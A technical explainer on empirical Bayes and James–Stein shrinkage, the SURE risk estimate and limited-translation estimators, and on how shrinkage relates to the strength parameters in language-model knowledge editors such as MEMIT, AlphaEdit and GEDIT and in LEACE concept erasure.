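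The name "empirical Bayes" and the general idea come from Robbins's 1956 paper, *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. Robbins considered an estimation problem that recurs many times, each time with a new true value from the same unknown prior. As measurements accumulate, a statistician can learn enough about the prior to imitate the Bayes rule, without assuming that the prior is normal. For Poisson counts, Robbins's estimate for a case with count x is (x + 1) times the number of cases with count x + 1, divided by the number with count x. If 100 cases had a count of 2 and 50 had a count of 3, the estimate for a case with a count of 2 would be 3 × 50/100 = 1.5.

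Efron and Morris tested their version on the batting averages of 18 major league players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. They pulled the averages toward the mean of the 18 instead of toward zero. Because that mean is estimated from the same data, the formula uses p − 3 in place of p − 2 and needs at least four measurements. The estimated factor was 0.209, which amounts to treating about four fifths of the early variation as luck. On a scale where every player's noise variance is 1, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken prediction was closer than the raw one for 15 of the 18 players.

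James and Stein's theorem treats the true means as fixed, so it holds without a prior. It guarantees that shrinking lowers the total expected error, but the expected error for an individual mean may rise. If the means really are draws from a common prior, shrinking also lowers the expected error for each one, averaged over that prior.

### Estimating the risk without knowing the truth

The James–Stein formula sets the amount of shrinkage for one particular kind of estimator. A more general tool estimates the risk of almost any estimator from the data alone, so that a statistician can compare several amounts of shrinkage and pick the one with the lowest estimate. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, developed it, and it is known as *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, or SURE:

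‖x − m̂‖² − pσ² + 2σ² · Σ ∂m̂_i/∂x_i

Every term in the expression can be computed without knowing the true means. The first term is the squared distance between the estimates and the measurements. Minimizing it alone would just copy the measurements, including their noise. The last term corrects for this by adding up how much each estimate changes when its own measurement changes. If the errors are normal and the estimator is sufficiently smooth, the expression equals the true risk on average.

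For an estimator that multiplies every measurement by a fixed factor c, the expression in the running example becomes 20(1 − c)² − 10 + 20c. It equals 10 at c = 1 (no shrinkage), 5.2 at c = 0.6, 5.0 at c = 0.5 and 10 again at c = 0. The minimum is at c = 0.5, which shrinks the measurements more than James and Stein's factor of 0.6.

The difference arises because the calculation treats c as fixed in advance, whereas the minimum at 0.5 came from the data. To allow for that, the statistician has to apply SURE to the whole procedure, including the step that chooses the factor. With σ² = 1 and a factor of 1 − a/‖x‖², the estimated risk is

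p − (2a(p − 2) − a²)/‖x‖²

The choice whose risk appeared to be 5.0 corresponds to a = 10, and its estimated risk is 7.0. James and Stein's a = 8 gives 6.8. Setting a = p − 2 gives the lowest estimated risk whatever the measurements are, and the reduction compared with no shrinkage is (p − 2)²/‖x‖². This is always positive when p is at least 3, so its average is also positive, which proves the theorem. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* presents the proof in this form.

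In *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) use SURE to decide how much a small data set should borrow from a related one. They move the small set's own estimate some fraction of the way toward an estimate that pools both sets. SURE is a quadratic function of that fraction, so a formula gives the fraction that minimizes it, and no data have to be set aside for validation. They warn that minimizing an unbiased estimate of the risk need not minimize the risk itself, because the chosen fraction depends on the data. In the example above, correcting for this dependence raises the figure from 5.0 to 7.0.

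SURE can also be far off in a single sample. Suppose all ten true means are zero and the estimator sets everything to zero, so its actual error is zero. SURE then equals ‖x‖² − 10, which averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 4.5. It is negative in more than half of all samples, although a squared error cannot be negative. This is a lot of noise when SURE is meant to guide a choice between risks of 5 and 10. The problem eases as p grows, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of p while the raw risk grows in proportion to p.

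### A lower total can hide a much worse estimate

The theorem covers the sum of the squared errors, which can fall even if the error for some of the means rises. Stein pointed this out in the 1956 paper. Information about unrelated means can't make a particular mean easier to estimate, so a smaller total has to come with a larger error for some of the means.

Suppose that one of 100 true means is 10, the others are zero, and the noise variance σ² is 1. The squared length of the true vector is 100, so the best common factor is about 0.5. The estimate for the unusual mean will be around 5, with a squared error of about 25, compared with 1 for the raw measurement. The other 99 means add about 25 in total. Shrinkage cuts the total error from 100 to about 50, but half of that comes from a single mean. Stein showed that this is roughly the worst case. In a group of p means, the squared error for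 one mean can rise to about p/4 times the noise variance, so the potential harm to a single mean grows with the size of the group. Stein considered this concentration of error possibly intolerable for some purposes, and recommended splitting very large problems into parts before shrinking.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a milder example, which simulates ten means. Nine lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Across a thousand runs, shrinkage reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine means, in most cases by about a third, but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth.

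Roberto Clemente was the unusual case in the baseball data. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, the shrunken prediction was .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Fans knew from earlier years that he was an exceptional hitter, but the method did not use that information and treated him as one of 18 interchangeable players.

Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, found the same pattern in tests of message wording and layout on Facebook. They took the results of 17 experiments as the truth and simulated smaller versions of each. Positive-part shrinkage lowered the total squared error by about 15 percent on average and raised it in none of the experiments. Errors fell for between 85 and 90 percent of the individual message variants. The variants whose errors grew were at the extremes, where an experimenter looks for the best one. Dimmery,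 Bakshy and Sekhon still preferred full shrinkage because it guards against overestimating an apparent winner, which often owes part of its lead to luck. Someone worried about harm to a rare but important case could reasonably prefer less shrinkage.

An average risk can't settle this disagreement. De Luca and Magnus (2021) note in *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators* that most studies compare only the trace of the mean squared error matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the risk for one mean, so an estimator can have a smaller trace without having a smaller risk for every mean.

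### Limiting how far any estimate moves

Efron and Morris addressed this weakness with the *limited-translation estimator*, which follows the James–Stein rule but never moves an estimate more than D standard deviations of noise from its measurement. If one of the ten measurements in the running example is 3.5, a factor of 0.6 would shrink it to 2.1, but with D = 1 the limit keeps the estimate at 2.5.

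The cap works because shrinkage harms an unusual mean through bias, and without a cap that bias grows with the mean's distance from the target. With the cap, a measurement far from the target shifts by D standard deviations, so the risk for that mean is about (1 + D²)σ². Efron and Morris had proposed compromises of this kind in 1971. They started with a known prior, where the Bayes rule has a high risk for any mean far from the prior's center, and then moved to priors estimated from the data.

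For the 18 baseball players, the largest possible risk for a single player under James–Stein is 4.60 times the noise variance. A cap of 0.68 standard deviations cuts this to 1.52 times and keeps 80 percent of James–Stein's reduction in total risk. The prediction for Clemente becomes .351, close to the actual .346. A slightly looser cap, designed to keep 90 percent of the reduction, gives .334.

The actual results were more mixed than the risks. Total squared error was 5.01 without a cap, about 4.5 with the looser cap and about 5.8 with the tighter one. Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of the season, had the worst prediction in every version. His early average was bad luck, so he needed more shrinkage than the cap allowed. The tighter cap raised his error from 1.08 to 1.49 standard deviations of noise, compared with 2.17 for the raw measurement. Nobody could have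 told from 45 at-bats alone that Clemente's start reflected skill and Munson's did not.

The cap also requires choosing D. A value near zero gives the raw measurements, and a very large one gives the James–Stein estimates. Efron and Morris quantify the tradeoff between the total risk and the worst single risk, but the right balance depends on what the estimates are for.

### Noise, targets and groups

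The amount of shrinkage depends on the noise variance σ². If σ² were 0.5 instead of 1 in the running example, the factor would be 0.8, and if it were 2, the factor would be 0.2. We can't tell which value is right from the measurements alone, because ‖x‖² reflects only the sum of τ² and σ². Stein noted that without separate information about the noise, no estimate is uniformly better than the raw one. But James and Stein showed that an independent estimate of the variance is enough. If it has n degrees of freedom, an adjusted formula keeps n/(n + 2) of the gain, or 83 percent when n = 10.

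In the SURE formula, any a between 0 and 2(p − 2) improves on the raw measurements. The James–Stein rule therefore keeps its guarantee with a fixed, wrong variance, as long as the assumed value is less than twice the true one. Assuming too little noise loses some of the improvement, and assuming more than twice the true amount can make the total error larger than that of the raw measurements.

When some measurements are noisier than others, a common shrinkage factor is no longer appropriate. Efron and Morris studied rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's rate was 29 percent above what its age distribution predicted, but few people had been tested there and the standard deviation was 30 percentage points. Another city's rate was 21 percent above, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Shrinking each city's figure by its own factor reduced the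 first to 3.5 percent and the second only to 19 percent, which reversed their order. Correlated errors require the full covariance matrix, and *Families of Minimax Estimators of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* derives unbiased risk estimates for the case where that matrix is unknown.

The remaining restrictions concern the error distribution and the loss, and the loss matters more. James and Stein stated without proof that some improvement is still possible when errors aren't normal, if they are uncorrelated and have finite fourth moments, but they had no formula they could seriously recommend for that case. If the loss is the largest single error instead of the sum of squared errors, Stein expected little or no improvement over the raw measurements. A loss that treats errors in opposite directions differently needs its own analysis.

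Shrinkage also requires choosing a target to shrink toward and which measurements to treat as one group. The theorem applies even to unrelated measurements, given a known noise variance on a common scale. Robbins illustrated this with a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. But no single target is likely to be close to all the true values in such a group, so shrinkage would usually reduce the risk very little.

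Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, give ten measurements with a noise variance of 1 that show the cost of a bad grouping:

−2.43, −1.17, 1.08, 1.39, 1.52, 8.3, 9.3, 10.02, 10.14, 10.61

The first five measurements cluster around 0 and the last five around 10. Shrinking all ten toward their common mean of 4.88 makes little sense, since none of them is near it, and the formula hardly shrinks them at all, with a factor of 0.97. Polyanskiy and Wu recommend treating the two groups separately. The factors are then 0.84 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, whose members differ by no more than noise would explain. The SURE estimate of total risk is 9.8 for the single group and 8.4 for the two groups. The 8.4 is somewhat too low because the groups were chosen by looking at the same ten measurements.

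Smaller groups can also limit shrinkage. Each group needs its own target and factor, so the formula subtracts 3 from p in every group. Twelve measurements split into four groups of three would allow no shrinkage toward the group means, because p − 3 would be zero in each group. A compromise is to let some groups contribute more than others. Jing and colleagues found that when they pooled several related data sets first, a few dissimilar ones distorted the target, and the method then borrowed too little from the similar ones. Their alternative adds one source at a time, starting with the most useful. On real data, it reduced mean squared error by 37.6 percent compared with using no other source.

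Robbins's approach can work without explicit groups. Under normal errors with variance 1, the Bayes estimate for any prior is x + f′(x)/f(x), where f is the density of all the measurements. This formula moves each measurement toward nearby values where measurements are more common. In the ten-number example, it would raise 8.3 toward 10 and lower 1.52 toward 0. Using it requires estimating f or the prior, which takes far more than ten measurements. The approach also needs a limit on how extreme the true means can be. Polyanskiy and Wu note that without one, the worst-case excess over the ideal Bayes risk is almost as large as the entire risk of the raw measurements.

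## The shrinkage factor inside closed-form edits

The closed-form editor MEMIT already shrinks its edits, writing only a fraction of the requested change. That fraction has the same form as the Bayesian factor τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the preservation weight μ controls it. But for one edit in one layer, changing μ scales the change at the target and at every neighbor by the same factor, so it can't make the edit more selective.

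### One edit in one layer

Take a single edit with key k. The layer currently returns W₀k, the engineer wants it to return v, and r = v − W₀k is the intended change. If Δ is the change to the weight matrix, MEMIT minimizes

‖Δk − r‖² + μ · tr(ΔC₀Δᵀ)

Here C₀ is the second-moment matrix of the old keys, the average of k₀k₀ᵀ over all of them. The trace equals the average squared change in the layer's outputs for those keys. (Using an average instead of a sum only changes the scale of μ.)

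We can find the minimum in two steps. First, require the edit to realize some fraction s of the intended change, so that Δk = s · r. Of all the weight changes that do this, the one that disturbs the old keys least is

Δ = s · r kᵀC₀⁻¹ / q, with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

and its average squared disturbance is s²‖r‖²/q. Second, choose s. Divided by ‖r‖², the objective is now (1 − s)² + μs²/q, which is lowest at

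s = q/(μ + q)

The number q measures how unusual the key k is. It is large when k points in directions that are rare among the old keys, where an edit disturbs little. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same fraction and calls q/μ the *editability* of the edit.

In the Bayesian formula, τ² stands where q stands here, and σ² where μ stands. The resemblance is only algebraic, because σ² was the variance of a measurement error and μ is a penalty that someone chose. James and Stein's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one μ to another. (Estimating μ from many edits is a separate idea.)

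MEMIT's default of μ = 15,000 is moderate compared with typical values of q. The average of q over the old keys equals the number of dimensions in a key, because the average of kᵀC₀⁻¹k is the trace of C₀⁻¹C₀. That number is 6,400 for GPT2-XL, 14,336 for LLaMA-3-8B and 16,384 for GPT-J. In one layer, an edit with average q would make 30, 49 and 52 percent of the intended change in these models, respectively.

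### What reaches a neighbor

A neighbor with key k′ passes through the same edited matrix. Its output changes by

Δk′ = c/(μ + q) · r, with c = kᵀC₀⁻¹k′

Dividing the change at the neighbor by the change at the target gives the spillover ratio ρ = c/q, which doesn't depend on μ. With q = 6 and c = 3, setting μ = 2 produces 6/8 = 75 percent of the full change at the target and 3/8 = 37.5 percent at the neighbor. Raising μ to 6 lowers these to 50 and 25 percent, but the ratio stays at 0.5.

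ρ depends only on the two keys and on C₀. It can be negative, and it can exceed 1. If the neighbor's own q is four times the target's, the neighbor can move up to twice as far as the target. Averaged over all the old keys, however, ρ² is exactly 1/q. When q is 14,336, a typical old key therefore moves less than 1 percent as far as the target. The penalty in the objective is this average, so a few close neighbors with ratios near 0.5 hardly affect it.

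ROME is an earlier editor that inserts one fact at a time. AlphaEdit uses a projection matrix, P, to confine each edit to directions the old keys barely use. Liu and colleagues show that the fraction of the edit made has the same form in both methods. Their version of ROME includes a stabilizing term, a, without which ROME makes the edit in full.

| Method | Weight change Δ | Realized fraction s | Spillover ratio ρ |
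|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | r kᵀC₀⁻¹/(μ + q) | q/(μ + q) | c/q |
| ROME | r kᵀC₀⁻¹/q | 1 | c/q |
| ROME with the term a | r kᵀC₀⁻¹/(aμ + q) | q/(aμ + q) | c/q |
| AlphaEdit | r kᵀP/(μ + kᵀPk) | kᵀPk/(μ + kᵀPk) | kᵀPk′/kᵀPk |

For a single edit, then, MEMIT is a weaker version of ROME that changes the same neighbors in the same direction, but by less. AlphaEdit can have a different spillover ratio because it replaces C₀⁻¹ with P.

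### Why behavior can still depend on μ

These formulas describe the outputs of one layer. The model's final answers can depend on μ even when ρ is fixed, most simply because an answer may change only when the edit passes a threshold. In the example with q = 6 and c = 3, suppose the target's new answer takes over once 40 percent of the change is applied, and the neighbor's answer becomes wrong at 30 percent. Both answers change at μ = 2, but only the target's changes at μ = 6. Any μ between 4 and 9 gives this second result, and a larger μ leaves the target's answer unchanged. A well-chosen μ can therefore change the target's answer and keep the neighbor's correct, but only if the target's threshold is low enough relative to the neighbor's.

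Accuracy scores don't show a drop in the probability of the correct answer unless the drop changes the model's answer. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 separate edits to LLaMA-3-8B, each on a fresh copy of the model. They then asked about other subjects for which the old answer was still correct. For example, after editing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, they asked about Léon Blum's. With all four editors tested, the model got between 21.2 and 21.7 percent of these questions right. But the probability of the correct answer had dropped by an average of 5.3 percentage points with ROME, 3.3 with MEMIT and 1.0 with their own method, GEDIT. These drops could add up over a series of edits.

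When MEMIT writes several facts at once, the fraction of each change it realizes depends on the matrix G with entries kᵢᵀC₀⁻¹kⱼ, and μ shrinks each eigenvector of G by its own factor. For two edits with q = 6 each and an overlap of 4, the eigenvalues of G are 10 and 2. At μ = 2, the batch realizes 83 percent of a change that both edits share but 50 percent of a change that is opposite in the two edits. At μ = 6, it realizes 62.5 and 25 percent. If a neighbor has c = 3 for the first edit and 0 for the second, the spillover ratio for the first edit's change falls from 0.75 at μ = 2 to 0.64 at μ = 6, so a larger μ improves selectivity here.

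MEMIT also spreads an edit over several layers. Each layer's share is the change still missing divided by the number of layers left, including itself. If the layers' contributions simply add up and each of five layers realizes half of its share, together they complete about 75 percent of the change, and the last layer supplies about a third of that. If each layer realizes its full share, the last one supplies only a fifth. μ therefore affects how much of the edit each layer carries, and if the spillover ratio differs between layers, the overall ratio also changes with μ.

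### Damping directions or blocking them

Since μ cancels from the ratio, selectivity in the single-edit case has to come from which directions the edit may use and how heavily each is penalized. MEMIT shrinks directions by degrees. In the coordinates where C₀ is diagonal, it divides each component of the key by how much the old keys use that direction. AlphaEdit's shrinkage is all-or-nothing, so it makes no change in directions that the old keys use more than a cutoff and gives the rest no individual protection.

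An example with two directions shows the difference. Suppose the old keys' average squared component is 4 along the first direction and 0.25 along the second, and the target's key is (2, 1). AlphaEdit blocks the first direction.

| Neighbor's key | ρ with MEMIT | ρ with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), overlaps in the common direction | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0, 1), overlaps in the rare direction | 0.8 | 1 |

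Blocking protects the first neighbor completely but leaves the second more exposed. If the target's key lies entirely in blocked directions, kᵀPk is zero and the edit has no effect, however small μ is.

The two methods also use different units for μ, which is compared with kᵀC₀⁻¹k in MEMIT and with kᵀPk in AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's default of 10 and MEMIT's 15,000 can therefore give edits of similar strength.

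Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing which directions the projection blocks, with μ fixed at 10. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B one after another. With AlphaEdit's usual projection, the model collapsed and gave none of the new answers. With a projection that blocked a different set of directions, it gave 77.8 percent of them.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits a different kind of model, one that looks up a stored vector for each short sequence of words. An edit changes these vectors, and the penalty λⱼ on changing vector j is larger for shorter or more frequent sequences. If the model adds up a prompt's vectors, each vector's share of the edit is proportional to 1/λⱼ. For example, if the penalty is 4 for "Alex" and 1 for "of Alex", a prompt that uses both gets 1.25/2.25 = 56 percent of the intended change, and a prompt that uses only "Alex" gets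 a fifth of that. Doubling both penalties would weaken the edit but leave the ratio at one fifth.

On CounterFact, EngramEdit produced the new answer for 97.0 percent of rephrased prompts, compared with 67.1 percent for the best alternative. Accuracy on neighboring subjects fell from 86.8 to 85.2 percent. The method also trains on several phrasings of each fact, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

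### No single μ fits every case

Liu and colleagues varied μ from 5,000 to 50,000 in runs of 10,000 consecutive edits. GEDIT inserted the most facts when μ was about 20,000 for GPT-J on CounterFact, 15,000 for GPT-J on the question-answering dataset ZsRE, and 10,000 for LLaMA on ZsRE. HSE, a version of MEMIT that also protects earlier edits, failed completely for LLaMA on CounterFact when μ was 20,000 or less, but inserted 40.2 percent of the facts at 50,000. The best value for HSE may be higher, since 50,000 was the largest tried.

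The results for GEDIT with LLaMA on CounterFact, in percent, show how much "best" depends on the measure:

| μ | New facts given | Neighbors still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 66.1 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 72.8 | 5.2 |
| 15,000 | 76.3 | 7.4 |
| 20,000 | 71.1 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 | 38.6 | 16.7 |

Before any editing, the model answered about 21.5 percent of the neighbor questions correctly, so setting μ to 15,000 maximizes the new facts but loses most of this accuracy. The single-edit formula also fails to predict the first column. A smaller μ applies more of each edit when it is written, yet fewer edits remained at the end with μ at 5,000 than at 15,000, probably because less restrained edits overwrite one another and damage the model.

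GEDIT replaces the fixed μ with a fixed editability. For each edit it computes q and sets μ = q/e, where e is the same for all edits, so every edit realizes the fraction e/(1 + e). At e = 1.25, that is 56 percent. An unusual key gets a large μ and a common one a small μ. (During a sequence of edits, the same rule scales a penalty that covers the keys of earlier edits too.)

When edits don't interact, using the same μ for all of them minimizes the MEMIT objective, which is the total squared shortfall plus μ times the total disturbance. The objective therefore doesn't support the adaptive rule. The two rules can be compared on three edits of equal size, with μ = 6 for the fixed rule and e = 1 for the adaptive one. Disturbance is the average squared change at the old keys, as a share of ‖r‖².

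| q | Fixed μ: realized | Fixed μ: disturbance | Adaptive: realized | Adaptive: disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.010 |

Both rules realize half of the change on average, but the adaptive rule disturbs the old keys more than twice as much in total, because it pushes hardest on the edits that disturb them most. The adaptive rule is useful when an edit must pass a threshold to work. If a new answer appears only when at least 40 percent of the change goes through, the fixed rule makes too little of the first edit to produce the new answer and goes further than needed on the third, while the adaptive rule produces all three new answers. Using the adaptive rule in effect replaces squared error with a loss that counts failed edits.

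Liu and colleagues tested the rule with e = 1.25 on three existing editors, making 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time. The rule raised the share of new facts the model gave after the last edit from 26.7 to 78.1 percent for HSE, from 54.6 to 77.5 for EMMET (a batch version of ROME) and from 83.7 to 84.1 for AlphaEdit. On LLaMA, the rule stopped HSE and EMMET from collapsing. AlphaEdit still collapsed, but after about 5,000 edits instead of 2,000.

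GEDIT combines the rule with a hard block on the directions the old keys use most. With it, LLaMA's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62 to 58 percent over 10,000 edits. With the other editors, the score fell to about 10 percent within the first few thousand. GPT-J's accuracy on neighbors fell more under GEDIT, from 14.3 to 6.1 percent, though with AlphaEdit it fell to 3.6 percent.

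The adaptive rule still requires someone to choose e and the number of directions to block. GEDIT blocks enough directions to cover a set share of the old keys' total variance. On GPT-J, changing that share from 90 percent to either 85 or 95 percent lowered editing success by about 10 points. Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee of an equal fraction holds only for single edits, not for batches, where edits can conflict.

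### What LEACE removes, and from where

Linear concept erasure uses the same geometry. *LEACE* (2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent: no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, every class has the same average activation, and the activations have zero covariance with the label. To meet these conditions while changing the activations as little as possible, LEACE centers the activations, rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and reverses the rescaling.

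With a yes-or-no concept, these steps reduce to one line. Let m be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix and δ the difference between the two class averages. LEACE maps an activation x to

x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The fraction is the share of δ that LEACE subtracts from x. It has the form c/q, with Σ in place of C₀. Multiplying it by the strength β scales the subtraction by the same factor for the target and its neighbors, so β has the same limitation as μ.

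*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies that BERT, an older language model, had turned into vectors. After erasure, linear classifiers did no better than guessing at the subject's gender, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted the subject's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between women and men in how often it recognized a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. The guarantee covers gender across the whole data set, not within each profession. It also doesn't cover nonlinear methods, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

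### Shrinking the covariance is not weakening the erasure

Σ must be estimated from a sample. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, the sample covariance matrix overestimates the largest variances and underestimates the smallest, and inverting it magnifies the second error. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, publishes LEACE as a software library. Its PyPI page, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, describes a component that accumulates the covariance statistics. In the GitHub discussion *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, norabelrose (2023) reports that the library shrinks its covariance estimate to make it robust to small samples.

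The code that norabelrose posted there comes from a theorem about large covariance matrices. With its default target, it simplifies to

Σ̂ = (1 − w) · S + w · t · I, with w = (p/n) · t²/V

S is the sample covariance matrix, p the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. The eigenvalues of S are the variances along its principal directions, t is their average, and V measures their spread. If the true variance were the same in every direction, sampling noise would make V about (p/n) · t². The weight w is therefore the share of the observed spread that noise could explain, as in the James–Stein factor. With p = 1,000, n = 2,000, t = 1 and V = 2, w is 0.25. Shrinkage then changes an estimated variance of 0.01 to about 0.26, and one of 10 to 7.75.

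The posted code doesn't cap w at 1, though this matters only when the variances are nearly equal. The positive-part rule fixes the same flaw in James–Stein. The formula for w is optimal for squared error in the entries of Σ as both p and n grow, but LEACE needs Σ⁻¹ and users care about neighbors, so the best w for those purposes could be different.

This is real statistical shrinkage, but it doesn't weaken the edit. If we replace Σ with any other invertible covariance matrix in the LEACE formula and apply it to the difference δ, the fraction is still 1. The class averages in the sample coincide for every w, and only the effect on other activations changes. Take δ = (2, 1), variances of 4 and 1 with no correlation, and a neighbor whose activation differs from the mean by (2, −1):

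| Edit | Class difference removed | Share of δ subtracted from the neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE with the true Σ | 100% | 0 |
| Covariance shrunk halfway (w = 0.5) | 100% | 0.37 |
| Covariance shrunk fully (w = 1) | 100% | 0.60 |
| LEACE at half strength (β = 0.5) | 50% | 0 |

Shrinkage can only do harm in this table because the true Σ is known. With a small sample, the unshrunk estimate could be much further from the true Σ. Full shrinkage treats all directions alike and gives a perpendicular projection. An older method called SAL does the same, apart from a constant shift. *LEACE* compares its own method with SAL by erasing parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B. Prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods remove everything a linear classifier could use, so most of the difference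 comes from damage to other information.

Any β other than 1 removes the guarantee entirely, because the edit is then an invertible linear map, and a linear classifier trained on the edited activations can recover the concept as well as before. A partial β still reduces the concept's effect on parts of the model whose weights stay fixed, such as its later layers, so it may be useful for changing what the model writes.

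### Protecting a chosen task

LEACE does not specifically protect information the user needs. In the biographies, gender and profession are correlated, so removing one distorts the other. A later projection, SPLINCE, also sets the covariance between the activations and the concept to zero, but it keeps the activations' covariance with a chosen task unchanged. Among the projections that satisfy both conditions, it uses the one that changes the activations least.

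The protection is all-or-nothing, as in AlphaEdit, and it may increase the change to other neighbors. In the example above, let the task's covariance with the activations point along (0, 1). LEACE would subtract half of δ from that direction. SPLINCE subtracts nothing from it, but subtracts all of δ from the neighbor, which LEACE didn't change. If the task pointed along (1, 1), closer to the concept, SPLINCE would subtract three times δ from the neighbor. If the task and the concept pointed the same way, no projection could satisfy both conditions. A two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect on the neighbor because the constraints allow only one projection, whereas a real model's thousands of dimensions allow many.

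SPLINCE's extra constraint also makes no difference if someone then refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same directions, so a linear map converts either method's output into the other's, and the refitted classifier makes the same predictions from both. SPLINCE can help when the classifier is trained with such a penalty or when the weights applied to the activations stay fixed, as they do inside an edited language model.

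## Estimating strength from many edits at once

If each edit were a noisy measurement of an ideal edit, and there were many edits to learn from, empirical Bayes could estimate the preservation weight μ as a ratio of variances, instead of leaving it as a penalty to be chosen. Nobody appears to have published such a procedure for unlearning, task vectors or steering vectors, but one could be built from standard components.

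The closest uses of the theory are in other parts of model training. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) derives a rule for reinforcement learning that pulls noisy estimates of each prompt's average reward toward a common value. *DisTaC* (2025) shrinks long task vectors to the length of short ones before merging them into one model, but the amount of shrinkage depends on the vectors' lengths, not on how noisy they are.

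### An edit as a noisy measurement

Suppose Δ* is the ideal weight change, which an engineer would make with unlimited examples of the concept. It would change the layer's output at the target's key k by Δ*k. With limited examples, the intended change r equals Δ*k plus an error with variance σ² in each coordinate.

The prior describes how large ideal changes tend to be. Let each row of Δ* be normal with mean zero and covariance τ²C₀⁻¹, where C₀ is the second-moment matrix of the old keys. Ideal edits are then small in directions the old keys use often and can be larger in rare ones. The ideal change at k has a variance of τ²q in each coordinate, where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k measures how unusual the key is. Given r, the average value of Δ* is

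Δ = r kᵀC₀⁻¹/(σ²/τ² + q)

This is MEMIT's update with μ = σ²/τ², and it makes a fraction q/(μ + q) of the intended change. If several edits measure the same Δ*, the calculation gives MEMIT's batch formula.

For example, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5 give μ = 2. With q = 2, the ideal change has a variance of 1, the same as the noise, so the edit should make 0.5 of the intended change. With q = 18, the variance is 9 and the fraction rises to 0.9.

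Under this interpretation, MEMIT's default of μ = 15,000 implies that, for an edit with average q in LLaMA-3-8B, slightly more than half of the variance in the intended change is error.

### Estimating the two variances

To estimate σ², the engineer can resample the examples that define an edit. If there are 20 phrasings, the engineer draws 20 at random with replacement, recomputes r, and repeats this a few hundred times to see how much r varies. This fails when a single example defines the edit. Every resample is then identical, so the estimated noise is zero and the formula gives full strength to the edit with the least evidence. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) estimates many quantities together and gives each its own shrinkage factor. It has a similar problem when standard errors are exactly zero, and leaves those cases out of part of the fit.

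The spread across edits gives τ². Under the prior, the average squared coordinate of r is τ²q + σ², so plotting it against q should give a straight line with slope τ² and intercept σ². If edits with q = 2 average 2 and edits with q = 18 average 10, the slope is 8/16 = 0.5 and the intercept is 1. The intercept is a check on the resampled σ². If the points are far from any line, the prior is wrong.

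When some edits are noisier than others, each gets its own μ = σ²/τ², and most of the benefit may come from a few edits. In *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), an application of empirical Bayes to estimates for individual schools, the average shrinkage factor for middle schools was 0.938, so most estimates changed little. But *Shrink Responsibly* estimates that shrinkage cut mean squared error by more than half, because most of the noise was in schools with much smaller factors. Among edits, the gain would probably be largest for concepts with few examples.

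Sampling noise in steering vectors seems modest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from random subsets of activation pairs with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. If the sampling errors are roughly perpendicular to the vector, as is usual in high dimensions, these figures imply a shrinkage factor of at least 0.76 for 100 pairs and 0.86 for 150. For 250 pairs, the default in that work, the factor would be at least 0.91, so sampling noise would justify weakening the vector by less than a tenth.

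Shrinkage can also strengthen an edit. Pulling r toward zero makes sense if most ideal changes are close to zero, but for a removal, zero means leaving the concept in place. Suppose someone removes 50 artists' styles from one image generator, and the intended changes have an average of δ. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* uses the form δ + w(r − δ), which pulls each estimate toward that average. If δ is 4 in some direction, r is 2 and w is 0.5, the result is 3, which is stronger than the measured change of 2. *Mixed Models and Shrinkage Estimation for Balanced and Unbalanced Designs* (2021) shows that standard statistical software can fit estimates of this kind.

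### What an equal fraction assumes

GEDIT, the editor that applies the same fraction of every intended change, is right under a different prior, in which ideal changes have the same typical size for every key. The plot against q would then be flat. The table compares rules when the size does grow with q, using one edit with q = 2 and one with q = 18, again with σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5. Error is the expected squared distance from the ideal change, per coordinate, summed over the two edits.

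| Rule | Fraction at q = 2 | Fraction at q = 18 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| μ = σ²/τ² | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
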